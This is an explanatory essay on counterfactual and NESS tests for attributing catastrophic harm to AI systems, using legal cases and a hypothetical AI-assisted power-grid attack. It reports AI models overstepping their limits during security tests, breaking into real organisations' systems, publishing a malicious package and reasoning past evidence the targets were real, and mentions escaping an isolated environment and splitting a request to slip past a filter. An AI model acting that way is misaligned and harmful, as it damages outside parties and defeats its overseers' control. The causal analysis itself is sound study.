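# Counterfactual necessity tests for attributing catastrophic harm to AI systems

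## What it means for an AI system to be necessary for a harm

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if some fact had been different. Counterfactual necessity tests use such statements to decide whether a factor caused a harm. The person applying the test imagines the world without the factor, keeps everything else the same as far as possible, and works out whether the harm would still have occurred. If it wouldn't have, the factor was necessary for the harm. Lawyers call the basic version the but-for test, and epidemiologists have developed related statistical methods for exposures such as tobacco smoke.

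The same reasoning now has to cover AI systems. Criminals have tried to use chatbots in cyberattacks, AI models have broken into the computers of real organisations during tests, and victims of a school shooting have sued a developer that had earlier banned the attacker's account. In such cases, someone has to decide whether the harm would have happened without the system or whether the system was one contributor among several. This is hard, partly because "the AI caused it" can mean several things.

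### Necessary, sufficient and contributory causes

A necessary cause, or but-for cause, is a factor without which the harm would not have occurred. A sufficient cause is enough to produce the harm. Most causes of interest are at best necessary. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* gives the example of the tuberculosis bacterium, which is present in every case of the disease but never produces it without other conditions. Pearce and Vandenbroucke (2019), in *Educational note*, describe phenylketonuria, a disorder that damages intellectual development. Certain genes and a diet high in phenylalanine, a common component of protein, are each necessary for the disease and are sufficient only together. Because almost everyone eats such a diet, its role is easy to miss and the disease looks entirely genetic, yet the way to prevent it is to change the diet.

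More than one cause can be necessary for the same harm, so necessity does not measure a cause's share of it. *The causal pie model* takes an illustration from the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman: a lamp shines because it has a bulb, a wire, a closed switch, a power grid and a power source. The light goes out if any one of them is removed, so each is 100% responsible and the total comes to 500%. A developer therefore cannot rebut a finding that its AI system was necessary for a disaster by showing that something else was necessary too, such as a criminal's decision or a utility's unrepaired software.

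Most necessary conditions interest no one. Michael Moore, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, notes that England's defeat of the Spanish Armada probably required oxygen in the air over England, timber in Scotland and the obesity of Henry VIII. The psychologist Tobias Gerstenberg makes the same point with the Big Bang in Stanford HAI's *Humans Use Counterfactuals to Reason About Causality. Can AI?* (2024). People pick a few causes from an endless list, using criteria beyond necessity.

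A contributory cause is a factor that played a part in producing the harm, whether or not the harm would have occurred without it. This definition is looser than necessity and includes causes that a necessity test misses. Philosophers distinguish dependence (the harm would not have happened otherwise) from production (the factor helped bring the harm about). *AUDITA* (2026), a proposed method for auditing failures in groups of AI agents, builds this distinction into its procedure. Dependence and production usually occur together, and the hard cases are those with only one of them.

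### Factual cause and legal responsibility

Neither kind of cause settles who should answer for a harm. Moore explains that causation in Anglo-American law has two parts. Cause in fact resembles a scientific question and is usually decided by the but-for test. Proximate cause, or legal cause, concerns whether the conduct and the harm are linked closely enough to support liability, and courts judge this partly by foreseeability. In the English case *Regina v. Blaue*, a man stabbed a woman who then refused medical treatment on religious grounds, knowing that she would die. She would have lived if he had not stabbed her, but whether he legally caused her death was a further question. Theorists still disagree about whether such questions are factual or matters of policy.

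Causation is only one element of a legal claim. A claimant in negligence must normally also show that the defendant owed a duty of care and was at fault in breaching it. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) describes the legal scholar Richard Wright's proposal to ask first whether the conduct was wrongful, then whether it was a cause of the injury, and finally whether other causes reduce or cancel the defendant's responsibility. Wright wanted the second question to be purely factual, with policy considered only in the first and third.

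Tony Honoré, in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, argued that causing harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal responsibility. An employer may have to pay for harm that an employee caused. A doctor who negligently fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive is a but-for cause of a murder that the resulting child commits decades later, but no court would hold the doctor responsible for it. Honoré also observed that modern law holds only human beings and bodies such as companies and states responsible. So when an AI system is a factual cause of a death, the defendant will be a developer, an operator or a user, and the claimant must connect the death to something the defendant did or failed to do.

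### Before the event and after it

Someone deciding whether to release a model wants to know whether it would make a catastrophe possible, while someone investigating a catastrophe wants to know whether the model did make it possible. The statisticians Dawid and Musio argue in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) that these are logically different problems and need different tools. Before the event, the outcome is unknown, but experiments can in principle supply its probability. After the event, the outcome is known, and perhaps every step that led to it is too. In Dawid and Musio's example, a woman took the cholesterol drug Lipitor and developed diabetes. Both events certainly happened, but it is uncertain whether the drug caused her diabetes, and no experiment on other patients can observe that relation directly. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) says that most science studies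 the likely effects of an exposure, while the law mostly needs the cause of an effect that has already occurred.

Courts make a related distinction between general causation, whether an agent can cause a kind of harm, and specific causation, whether it did so in a particular case. More than three thousand women sued Pfizer over Lipitor and had to establish both. The court found that they had not shown general causation for doses of 10, 20 and 40 milligrams. It left the question open for 80 milligrams, then found specific causation unproven for the two women whose cases it examined closely. Early studies of smoking found that people who smoked 10 to 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at about ten times the rate of nonsmokers, which is powerful evidence that smoking can kill. But Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) write in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, a chapter for American judges,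 that using such a figure to decide what killed one plaintiff is "beyond the limits of epidemiology", although courts have developed probabilistic ways of doing it.

Whether a question is asked before or after the event is separate from whether it is general or specific. *Causality without potential outcomes and the dynamic approach* (2019) points out that a forward-looking question can concern a single individual, as when a doctor predicts how one patient will respond to a treatment. A backward-looking question can also be general. An official could look back over a year of cyberattacks and ask how many would have failed without AI, without determining whether any particular attack would have.

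Different people ask these questions for different purposes. Evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, mostly ask general questions before any harm has occurred. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reports on such research. Some evaluators also measure uplift, the improvement in a person's performance that comes from access to an AI system. Regulators use these results to decide what developers must do before releasing a model, and after an accident they ask whether a developer broke the rules. Incident investigators examine a particular event after it happens, usually to explain it and prevent a recurrence. Courts examine the same event with the narrower aim of attributing it to someone, and they must apply burdens of proof. Even when an investigator has usefully reported six necessary causes of an accident, a judge still has to decide whether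 the one before the court makes the defendant liable.

### Three ways an AI system enters a catastrophe

The most familiar way an AI system contributes to harm is by helping a person who intends it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which people tried to use its model Claude for cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse, among other things. In such cases a person decides whether to cause the harm, and whether the system was necessary depends heavily on what that person would have done without its help.

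An AI system can also cause harm through its own actions without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Removing either the models or the misconfiguration would have prevented the intrusions, so both were necessary for the harm.

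The remaining route is a failure to prevent or report harm. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. DW reports that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police. The plaintiffs suing OpenAI allege that its investigators saw a credible threat and recommended alerting the police, and that the team responsible for public relations overruled them (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI denies this account, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting the authorities. The company has asked the court to dismiss the suits (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

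The automated system did flag the account in this case, and the disputed failure is that of the people who decided what to do next. That failure was necessary for the deaths only if the police would have prevented them after receiving a report. Moore notes that courts usually impose no liability for failing to prevent a harm. They make exceptions for people who had a special status, undertook to help or created the danger, but only if the harm depended on the failure.

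The difference between helping and acting affects how ordinary people assign causes, which matters when a jury decides what caused a harm. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave participants a story in which a user and an AI system cause bank accounts to be hacked. When the user ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's causal role at 82 out of 100 and the AI's at 62. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose hacking as the means, the ratings were 51 for the user and 80 for the AI. Participants also estimated how likely the losses would have been without each party. When the user ordered the hacking, these estimates did not differ significantly between the user and the AI, although the causal ratings did. These are intuitions about a short invented story, but they suggest that people consider something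 besides necessity when they name a cause, probably who chose the harmful act.

### One attack in four variants

Suppose a criminal group wants to shut down a regional power grid. It asks model A, a commercial AI system, for a program to disable the control computers at a set of substations. Model A supplies one, the group runs it, the grid fails, and people who depend on electrically powered medical equipment die.

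The case is invented but plausible. In August 2026 the NSA, the FBI and other American agencies warned that unidentified attackers were using AI-generated scripts to prepare attacks on industrial controllers, computers that run pumps and other equipment in the energy and water industries. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) quotes the agencies calling this "an active threat". More recently, *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* (Sabin, 2026) reported evidence of Iranian hackers using AI for attacks on critical infrastructure.

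Now hold A's work fixed and change the surroundings.

In variant (a), the group could not have written the program itself or obtained a substitute from another model, an expert or published code.

In variant (b), model B would have worked equally well. The group didn't use B because A had already done what the group needed, but it would have used B if A had been unavailable.

In variant (c), the group used both models. A's program disabled one set of substations and B's disabled another at the same moment. Losing either set alone would have brought down the grid.

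In variant (d), the grid now survives the loss of any one set of substations but fails if it loses two. The group uses A, B and a third model, C, and each model's program disables one set.

| Variant | Was A necessary? | Was A's program enough, given the other circumstances? | What would have to be absent for the grid to stay up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Only A would have served | Yes | Yes | A |
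| (b) B available but unused | No | Yes | A and B together |
| (c) A and B both used, each enough | No | Yes | A and B together |
| (d) A, B and C used, any two enough | No | No | Any two of the three |

In the table, "enough" means enough in the particular circumstances, which is how Honoré points out that lawyers judge necessity and sufficiency. In all four variants, those circumstances include the group's decision to run A's program and control computers that the program could disable. If either had been missing, the program would have done nothing.

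The variants can be written as equations in the style of *Actual Causation & Responsibility*, an interactive teaching page from Utrecht University. A, B and C each equal 1 if that model's program is running and 0 if it is not, and G equals 1 if the grid fails. Variant (a) is G = A. Variant (c) is G = max(A, B), so setting A to 0 changes nothing while B stays at 1. Variant (d) is G = 1 whenever A + B + C is at least 2. Variant (b) also uses G = max(A, B), but adds B = 1 − A because B's program runs only if A's does not. B is therefore 0 when A is 1, and setting A to 0 changes B to 1, so G remains 1.

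By this test, A was necessary for the harm in (a) but not in the other three cases, although it wrote the same program each time and the program disabled the same substations. The "no" in (b) is odd because it depends entirely on something that never happened. In (c), B was not necessary either, so the test attributes the outage to neither model, even though their two programs brought down the grid. In (d), none of the three models was necessary, and none could have done the damage alone.

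Courts do not accept those results when the actors are people. Moore's survey of Anglo-American cases finds liability in all four patterns for culpable actors whose conduct was actually at work, and none for a backup that never operated. Courts evidently impose liability more widely than their official test allows, and theorists devised the NESS test largely to explain this practice. Under that test, a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. Whether A's developer would be liable is a separate question, because the need to prove fault and the group's own criminal decision would still be obstacles.

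In every variant, an evaluator who tested A before its release would have found that it could write the program, and A's usage logs would be the same. To tell (a) from (b), an investigator has to look beyond A's records and find out what B could have done and whether the group would have used it.

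## The but-for test, and what is imagined away

### The rule in tort and criminal law

The standard American statement of the but-for test is section 26 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law of civil wrongs that the American Law Institute writes and courts may adopt. Under section 26, as quoted in Open Casebook's *Causation in Fact*, conduct is a factual cause of harm if the harm "would not have occurred absent the conduct". A separate section covers harms with more than one sufficient cause.

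The test can clear a defendant who was at fault. In *Doull v. Foster* (2021), a case before the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, a nurse practitioner had attributed a patient's shortness of breath to asthma and allergies when the patient had blood clots in her lungs. The patient died four years later. The jury found that the nurse practitioner had been negligent but that her negligence had not caused the death. It probably believed a defence expert, who testified that the disease had been developing for months and that an earlier diagnosis would have changed nothing. The family argued on appeal that the judge should have asked whether the negligence was a "substantial contributing factor". The court instead dropped that test for most negligence cases, without deciding whether to keep it for those about asbestos and toxic substances. It feared that jurors who heard the phrase would not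 ask whether the negligence had made any difference.

People also use but-for reasoning outside court. Robertson (2009), in *Causation in the Restatement (Third) of Torts*, points out that someone who asks "Did I wake you?" wants to know whether the other person would have stayed asleep without the noise. When people make predictions, they ask about sufficiency instead. For example, a driver who wonders whether they can reach the next petrol station wants to know whether they have enough fuel.

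Criminal courts generally use the but-for test too, unless the wording of the statute calls for a different one. The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *Burrage v. United States* (2014). Marcus Burrage sold a gram of heroin to Joshua Banka, a long-time drug user in the middle of a binge. Banka died within a day, with oxycodone and other drugs also in his body. Federal law imposes a 20-year minimum sentence when death "results from" the use of a drug that the defendant sold. Two medical experts testified that the heroin had contributed to the death. Neither could say that Banka would have lived without it, although one thought that his death would have been much less likely. The trial judge told the jurors that a contributing cause was enough, and they convicted Burrage.

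The Supreme Court reversed that part of the conviction. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that "results from" ordinarily means but-for causation. In his example, if a baseball team's first batter hits a home run and the team wins 1–0, everyone would agree that the victory resulted from the home run, but no one would say so if the team won 5–2. The government wanted the law to cover any drug that contributed to a fatal mixture. Scalia answered that Congress could have written "contributes to" and had not. He also doubted that anyone could apply the looser standard, since the government's lawyer could not specify how large a contribution had to be. Scalia asked whether it would be enough for a drug to make the death 50 percent more likely, or 15 percent, or five.

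The Court limited its decision to drugs that would not have killed the victim on their own. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg agreed with the result because courts should resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, but she did not accept that the same words must have the same scope in every law. *Burrage* therefore does not settle what "results from" would mean in a statute about AI, but anyone who drafts one using that phrase should expect courts to start from but-for causation. The case also shows how demanding the test can be. An investigator who could say only that an AI system had made an attack much more likely to succeed would be in the same position as the medical experts in *Burrage*.

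### Four things to remove

In Banka's case, it was obvious that we should imagine away the heroin and leave the other drugs in his body. With an AI system, we could imagine away several different things, and the answer can depend on which one we choose.

In variant (a) of the grid attack, only model A could have supplied the program. In variant (b), the group could have used model B instead. In either variant, A's developer might offer the model online with no filter to refuse requests for sabotage programs. Alternatively, the developer might have published the model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run a copy on their own machines, and the group might have used such a copy.

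| Removal | What the imagined world still contains | Necessary in (a)? | Necessary in (b)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | The group, human experts and published code | Yes | Yes, if no expert or published code could have replaced B |
| Model A | Every other model | Yes | No |
| The lack of a filter | Model A with a working filter | Yes, if the group could not have got round the filter | No, if the group would have turned to B |
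| The release of A's weights | Model A, available only online | Yes, if the online service would have refused | No, if the group would have turned to B |

A legislature might imagine away all AI to ask how much damage the technology does. This test is of little use against a defendant, because no defendant made all AI. A world without AI is also the hardest to picture, because the grid operator may use AI to detect intruders, and that would disappear too.

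The lack of a safeguard can be necessary for the harm even when the model itself is not. Suppose, in variant (b), that the missing safeguard is a monitor that reports sabotage requests to the police. If A did not exist, the group would go to B and the grid would still fail. If A had the monitor, the police might arrest the group before it tried anything else, which would prevent the outage.

Each of the two faults in the table can also keep the other from counting as necessary. Suppose the developer left out the filter and published the weights. If the developer had added a filter, the group would have used the published weights, and if it had not published the weights, the group would have used the unfiltered service. Neither fault was necessary for the harm, even in variant (a), so a developer with two faults seems better off than a developer with one. The harm had more than enough causes,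 but here the claimant can give a simpler answer by treating both faults as one course of negligent conduct and imagining both corrected.

The date of the imagined change also matters, particularly for weights. If the developer had withdrawn them the day before the attack, the group would still have had its copy, so the imagined change has to come before the download.

### The careless part of the conduct

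Negligence law narrows these choices with the principle of tortious-aspect causation, associated with Wright's *Causation in Tort Law* (1985). The claimant has to connect the injury to the aspect that made the conduct wrongful, not just to the conduct as a whole or to a product.

Robertson turns this into a procedure. One identifies the injury and the allegedly negligent conduct, then imagines a world in which the defendant corrects that conduct just enough to make it non-negligent and nothing else changes. The final step is to ask whether the injury would probably have been avoided. When a speeding motorist hits a pedestrian, the comparison is with the same motorist on the same road at a safe speed. Comparing with an empty road would make every driver a cause of any collision they were in. Similarly, a man who hurts himself with a product and complains that it carried no warning will probably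 lose if he admits that he would not have read one, because the lack of a warning was not necessary for his injury, even though the product was.

The same would be true of AI developers wherever the claim is based on negligence. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence should be the main basis of liability for developing and releasing foundation models, the general-purpose models behind today's leading AI systems. Proof that the grid would have survived without model A would then not be enough. If the developer had taken every reasonable precaution, there would be no carelessness to correct and the claim would fail, even in variant (a).

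The imagined filter is only the one a reasonable developer would have installed, which may be far from perfect. Suppose it would have refused a plain request for a sabotage program but missed the same request split into twenty harmless-looking pieces. If the group split its request, the lack of a filter made no difference. The standard of care therefore determines both whether the developer was at fault and what the world without the fault looks like. A stricter standard makes it more likely that the developer will be found at fault and that the fault will be found necessary for the harm.

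Under strict liability, a claimant does not have to prove carelessness, so the court would instead imagine away the dangerous activity or the defect in the product. Ramakrishnan also proposes letting a claim reach the jury without further evidence of carelessness when a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong. A claimant who relied on that rule might not be able to point to a particular careless step, so the court would presumably have to imagine the model without the malfunction, which is a much larger change than adding a filter.

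### Which harm

The answer also depends on how one describes the harm. Everyone dies eventually, so if the harm is that a person is dead, no act is ever a but-for cause of it. Courts ask about the particular death, at about the time it occurred. Scalia wrote in *Burrage* that poison is a but-for cause of a sick man's death if he would have lived without it, and he must have meant that the man would have lived longer.

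Suppose a woman on a home ventilator dies at nine in the evening, when the grid fails. Without model A, the group would have made a cruder attack at midnight that cut power to a fifth of the region, including her street. Model A was necessary for her death at nine, but not for her death within a day of that time. It was also necessary for a blackout of the whole region. Whether it was necessary therefore depends on how the outcome is described. If the description includes the exact instant the outage began, almost everything becomes necessary, since even a slightly longer program would have changed that instant. Very little is necessary for an outcome as broad as "a cyberattack on a power company this decade".

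In a lawsuit, the claimant's injury limits how the harm can be described, and the law can also count worsening an injury as a separate harm. Under the Massachusetts jury instruction *Motor Vehicle Negligence* (2024), jurors decide whether the negligence "caused (or worsened)" the plaintiff's injuries. The same approach works for attacks of different sizes. Suppose the group's attack killed 60 people, and the cruder attack it would otherwise have carried out would have killed 20 of them. Model A was not necessary for a deadly attack, but it was necessary for an attack of that size and for 40 of the deaths. It may be impossible to identify those 40, but that is a problem of proof. One should therefore check that two investigators are describing the same harm before comparing their findings.

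### Measuring harm against a default

Researchers who want AI systems to avoid causing harm need to write these choices down explicitly. Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm* (2022), start from the most widely accepted philosophical definition, on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. They replace "without it" with a default action chosen for the case. The harm done by an action, given what happened, is

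harm = Σ P(y\*) × max(0, U(y\*) − U(y)).

Here y is the actual outcome and y\* is an outcome that the default action might have produced. P(y\*) is the probability of y\* under the default action, given everything known about the actual case, and U is the value of an outcome to the person affected. The maximum means that only losses count, so a gain in one possible world cannot cancel a loss in another.

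Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 percent survive. Treatment 2 also has an 80 percent survival rate, but it cures those 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent. Doctors prefer treatment 1, and the formula explains why. If the default is no treatment, treatment 1 does no harm, because it never kills anyone. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1, since half of the 20 percent it kills would have recovered without it. Finding this difference requires knowing how each treatment works as well as how many patients survive.

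The result depends on the default. If a doctor gives a patient nothing, the doctor has done no harm compared with no treatment, but the expected harm is 0.3 compared with treatment 1, which raises survival from 50 to 80 percent and never kills. Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo as the default when the question is what a medicine does, and standard clinical practice when the question is whether a doctor's negligence did harm. In the grid case, using a placebo is like removing model A, and using standard practice is like giving the model the filter that a careful developer would have installed.

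In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern instead define the default as a level of well-being. An event harms someone if the outcome is worse than that level and the event, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one. Their definition of cause is also broader than the but-for test, because it allows some surrounding facts to be held as they actually were. In one of their examples, a military drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake when rebels were about to kill everyone in it. The refugees would have died either way, so under the basic formula of Richens and colleagues, the drone did no harm if the default is not to bomb. Beckers and colleagues conclude that the drone harmed them. The two approaches disagree in the same way about variant (b) of the grid attack, where model B stood ready.

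Beckers and colleagues expect people to disagree about the default and consider this an advantage of their definition. In another of their examples, a diagnostic system that is more accurate than doctors overall misses an operable brain tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares the death with the probable outcome of a human diagnosis. The hospital says that using the system was the best policy and that only outcomes possible under that policy are relevant. Both sides can agree on every medical fact and still disagree about whether the system harmed the patient.

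Both definitions leave the choice of default to the person applying them, but require that person to state it. This is useful because a hidden default can decide a case without anyone having argued for it. For attribution after a disaster, a default action is probably easier to work with than a default level of well-being. An investigator can describe what a careful developer would have done and try to trace the consequences, whereas deciding what level of well-being the victim was entitled to is a moral judgement from the start.

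### More than one necessary cause

The family in *Doull* argued that the but-for test could not work with several possible causes, because no single one could be the "sole" cause. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court called this a mistake, because a harm can have several necessary causes, as the light of Rothman's lamp does. An insurer used the same confusion as a tactic in a case that Open Casebook recounts. A drunk driver ran a stop sign and hit a car, and her insurer refused to admit that running the stop sign had caused the collision, arguing that the cause might have been her drinking, her speed or her inattention. The trial judge penalised the insurer for the denial, and the appeal court was not persuaded by the insurer's philosophical doubts.

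Anthropic's test incidents are a real AI case with several candidates for what to imagine away. Four Claude models were doing security exercises that required them to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The July report covered three incidents, and Anthropic found a fourth in August. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly the same as the fictional target's. An internal research model broke into an unrelated organisation's system after the model's assigned target shut down. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also attacked outsiders.

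In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic says it believes that none of the four incidents would have occurred if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. That is very likely right, but it assumes that the models would not have broken out. OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment in July by exploiting an unknown software flaw. The finding also applies only to these four incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions, and no misconfiguration was necessary for it because the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

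Anthropic does not report restarting the exercises without the instruction's statement that they were a simulation with no internet access, so there is no direct test of whether that statement was necessary. The company did rerun the models from partway through the original runs with edited evidence, and the results differed by model.

By the end, the internal research model's attack seems to have depended on its false belief that its surroundings were simulated. At the point where it had originally stopped, it stopped in only 5.5 percent of reruns, but it stopped every time when Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real. Mythos 5 was less responsive. Just before it committed to the PyPI plan, stronger hints that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which it acknowledged this possibility from about 11 to 88 percent, but it went ahead about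 as often as before. Only a flat statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading by its original route, and in 22 percent of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload instead.

The simulation claim probably wasn't what led Opus 4.7 to act against the target. In its reasoning, the model described the target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. Adding a record that showed a long-established business made almost no difference, and the model still acted against the target in about two-thirds of reruns. A note from the operator prohibiting access reduced this to zero. The original prompts did not state which systems were off limits, and for this model that omission is more plausibly necessary to the harm than the false simulation claim.

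These reruns also show how hard it is to decide what to remove. Deleting a false sentence leaves the model with no information about its surroundings, while replacing it with a true one or adding a prohibition gives the model information it never had. Most of Anthropic's edits are replacements or additions, so they show what would have prevented the harm from that point on without showing that the original sentence produced it.

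The models' conduct was necessary in the obvious sense that they carried out the intrusions. A more useful test compares them with a model that behaved well in the same position. Anthropic describes the misconduct as biased reasoning about evidence that the systems were real, together with recklessness in pursuing the task. It gave Mythos 5 and other models the transcript up to the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, then sampled one further step. Mythos 5 held back about 23 percent of the time, the later Mythos 5.1 about 85 percent, and Claude Opus 5 every time. But on the internal research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never held back. These results make it likely that better conduct would have prevented the PyPI incident, but they cover only one step in a run of nearly 1,900 actions, and a model that held back once could have returned to the plan later.

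The early Opus 4.6 model tried to abandon its task eight times, but a faulty command kept the session going. We could also imagine away that command, or Anthropic's decision to switch off its usual cybersecurity safeguards for the tests. Anthropic's classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests, would have stopped the three incidents it studied in depth. But they would have reacted to the instructions for the exercise before the models did anything wrong, so imagining the safeguards switched on amounts to imagining that the tests never took place.

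In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developers intend. By September, it was calling the configuration error the "proximate cause" and the models' misaligned behaviour a second failure. The misconfiguration was necessary for the incidents under both assessments. Anthropic had changed its mind about how a well-behaved model should have responded to the evidence, a question that a but-for test cannot answer.

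## Harms with more than enough causes, and the NESS test

The but-for test works when a harm has several necessary causes, but it is problematic when the harm has more than enough causes. The standard legal example is the Supreme Court of Minnesota's *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul and Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920). Jacob Anderson argued that sparks from a railway engine had started a fire in a bog near his land in August 1918, and that the fire smouldered until 12 October, when it flared up and burned his property. The railway answered that other fires, of unknown origin, had come in from the west and northwest that day and would have destroyed the property anyway.

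Suppose the bog fire and the western fires both reached Anderson's land, and either would have burned everything on it. Removing only one of them would not have prevented the damage, so under the but-for test neither caused it, even though fire destroyed the property.

The railway asked the trial judge to tell the jury that it owed nothing in those circumstances, a rule it took from an 1898 Wisconsin case. The judge refused and told the jurors to decide whether the bog fire was a "material or substantial factor" in the damage. They awarded Anderson $2,162.83, and the state supreme court upheld the award. It reasoned that if two railways' fires had merged, each railway would have been liable for the whole loss, and it would not excuse a railway merely because nobody knew who had started the other fire. Minnesota also had a strict statute on railway fires, but the court thought the result would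 be the same without it. *Anderson* is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests, because the court doubted that the evidence raised the problem of two sufficient fires and only assumed that it did for the sake of argument.

### Operating causes and idle backups

Two situations can leave a harm with no necessary cause. In overdetermination, two or more causes operate, and each is enough to produce the harm. In pre-emption, one cause produces the harm, and a backup that would otherwise have produced it never operates. The merged fires are a case of overdetermination, as is variant (c) of the grid attack, where the programs from models A and B each disabled enough substations to bring down the grid. Variant (b) is pre-emption, because the group would have used B but never had to.

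Two pollution examples from Utrecht University illustrate the difference. In the first, two factories on a river each dump enough waste to block a water plant's intake. In the second, two ships are heading for a harbour to dump waste illegally. Ship A arrives first and dumps its waste, the authorities close the harbour, and ship B has to turn back. Under the but-for test, neither polluter was necessary on its own in either case; only the two together were. That result is tolerable for the factories but plainly wrong for the ships, because all the waste in the harbour came from ship A.

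Sometimes only timing separates overdetermination from pre-emption. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, discuss a man who drinks a poison with no antidote and is also shot. If the poison and the bullet take effect at the same moment, his death is overdetermined. If the bullet kills him before the poison acts, the bullet has pre-empted the poison. Likewise, if A's and B's programs attacked the same grid control computers, and A's disabled them a minute before B's would have, B's program would have run but achieved nothing.

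Describing the man's death in exact detail would make both the poison and the bullet necessary for it, but it would also make almost everything else necessary, as with the exact instant of the blackout. Fumerton and Kress give the example of a nearby pedestrian whose body exerted a slight gravitational pull on the bullet.

### What courts tell juries

American law at first dealt with surplus causes by using the phrase "substantial factor". Under section 432 of the second Restatement of Torts (1965), if two forces are at work, one because of the defendant's negligence, and each is enough to cause the harm, a jury may find that the negligence was a substantial factor in it. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court explained in *Doull* that this went wrong because the drafters, who needed the phrase for one rare problem, also used it as their general term for causation in negligence cases, most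 of which still required but-for causation. The phrase is odd even for surplus causes, since it calls a factor substantial when it may have made no difference. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Judicial Opinions* (2022) adds that people came to confuse the two-fires rule with the use of "substantial factor" in claims about toxic substances. In those claims, the usual difficulty is that a claimant cannot prove which exposure caused the illness.

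Section 27 of the third Restatement drops the phrase. As Open Casebook quotes it, the section treats each of several acts as a factual cause if each alone would have been a but-for cause of the harm "at the same time" without the others. Massachusetts adopted this approach in *Doull* and told trial judges to explain it with the Restatement's illustration. Two campers independently fail to put out their campfires, and the fires merge and destroy a hunting lodge that either fire would have destroyed alone. The jury can find causation without a but-for finding, provided each cause was sufficient and operating when the harm occurred. The state's model instructions in *Premises Liability* (2024) reserve this direction for "the rare case".

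Variant (c) fits section 27 well, and both models' programs are factual causes of the outage, but the other variants fit badly. In (b), only A's program was in operation, so a court that took the Massachusetts instruction literally would go back to the but-for test and clear A. According to Moore's survey of the cases, courts don't do this. In (d), where the grid survives the loss of one program's targets but not two, A's program would not have caused the outage without the others, so it does not meet the wording of section 27 either.

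The Restatement's commentary gives some help with (d) by describing causal sets, groups of conditions that together bring about a harm. It allows for competing sets, which in (d) would be A with B, A with C, and B with C. But the Massachusetts court treats causal sets as an optional aid to thinking that leaves the but-for requirement in place. It also quotes the U.S. Supreme Court's statement in *Paroline v. United States* (2014) that conduct neither necessary nor sufficient for an outcome "cannot in a strict sense be said to have caused the outcome". By that standard, none of the three models in (d) would count as a cause, although the Supreme Court accepted in the same opinion that tort law sometimes needs a less demanding standard.

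Section 27 also leaves open how much each defendant owes. Sebok (2024), in *Damages*, describes a draft of the Restatement's rules on remedies under which both wrongdoers are open to liability for the damage if two wrongful causes operate together. The drafters took no position on cases where one cause is wrongful and the other innocent. So if lightning rather than model B had disabled the other substations in (c), a developer at fault for A's program would have caused the blackout, but the draft has no rule for what the developer would owe the victims.

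The draft gave more definite answers about causes that come one after the other, though Sebok finds them hard to reconcile. He imagines a basketball player with a five-year contract worth a million dollars a year. A careless cyclist ends the player's career, and a year later a careless doctor does something that would have ended it anyway. Under the draft, the cyclist owes all five million. If a natural event had done what the doctor did, the cyclist would owe only one million. The cyclist's conduct and its effect on the player are the same in both versions, so the four-million-dollar difference has to come from a view about fairness rather than causation.

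### The NESS test

Legal theorists have tried to cover all these cases with a single test, which Wright named NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, a factor is a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the harm. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed a version in 1959. According to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, it was largely identical to the one Wright developed in 1985, drawing on their work and that of the philosopher J. L. Mackie.

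To apply the test, an investigator lists the conditions that existed before the harm and picks a set of them that was enough to produce it. The investigator then removes the suspected cause from the set. If the remaining conditions are no longer enough, the removed condition was a cause. Unlike the but-for test, this test allows the set to leave out other conditions that were also present. Beckers (2020) explains in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* that Wright calls this weak necessity, meaning that a factor only has to be necessary for one sufficient set, even if other sufficient sets exist.

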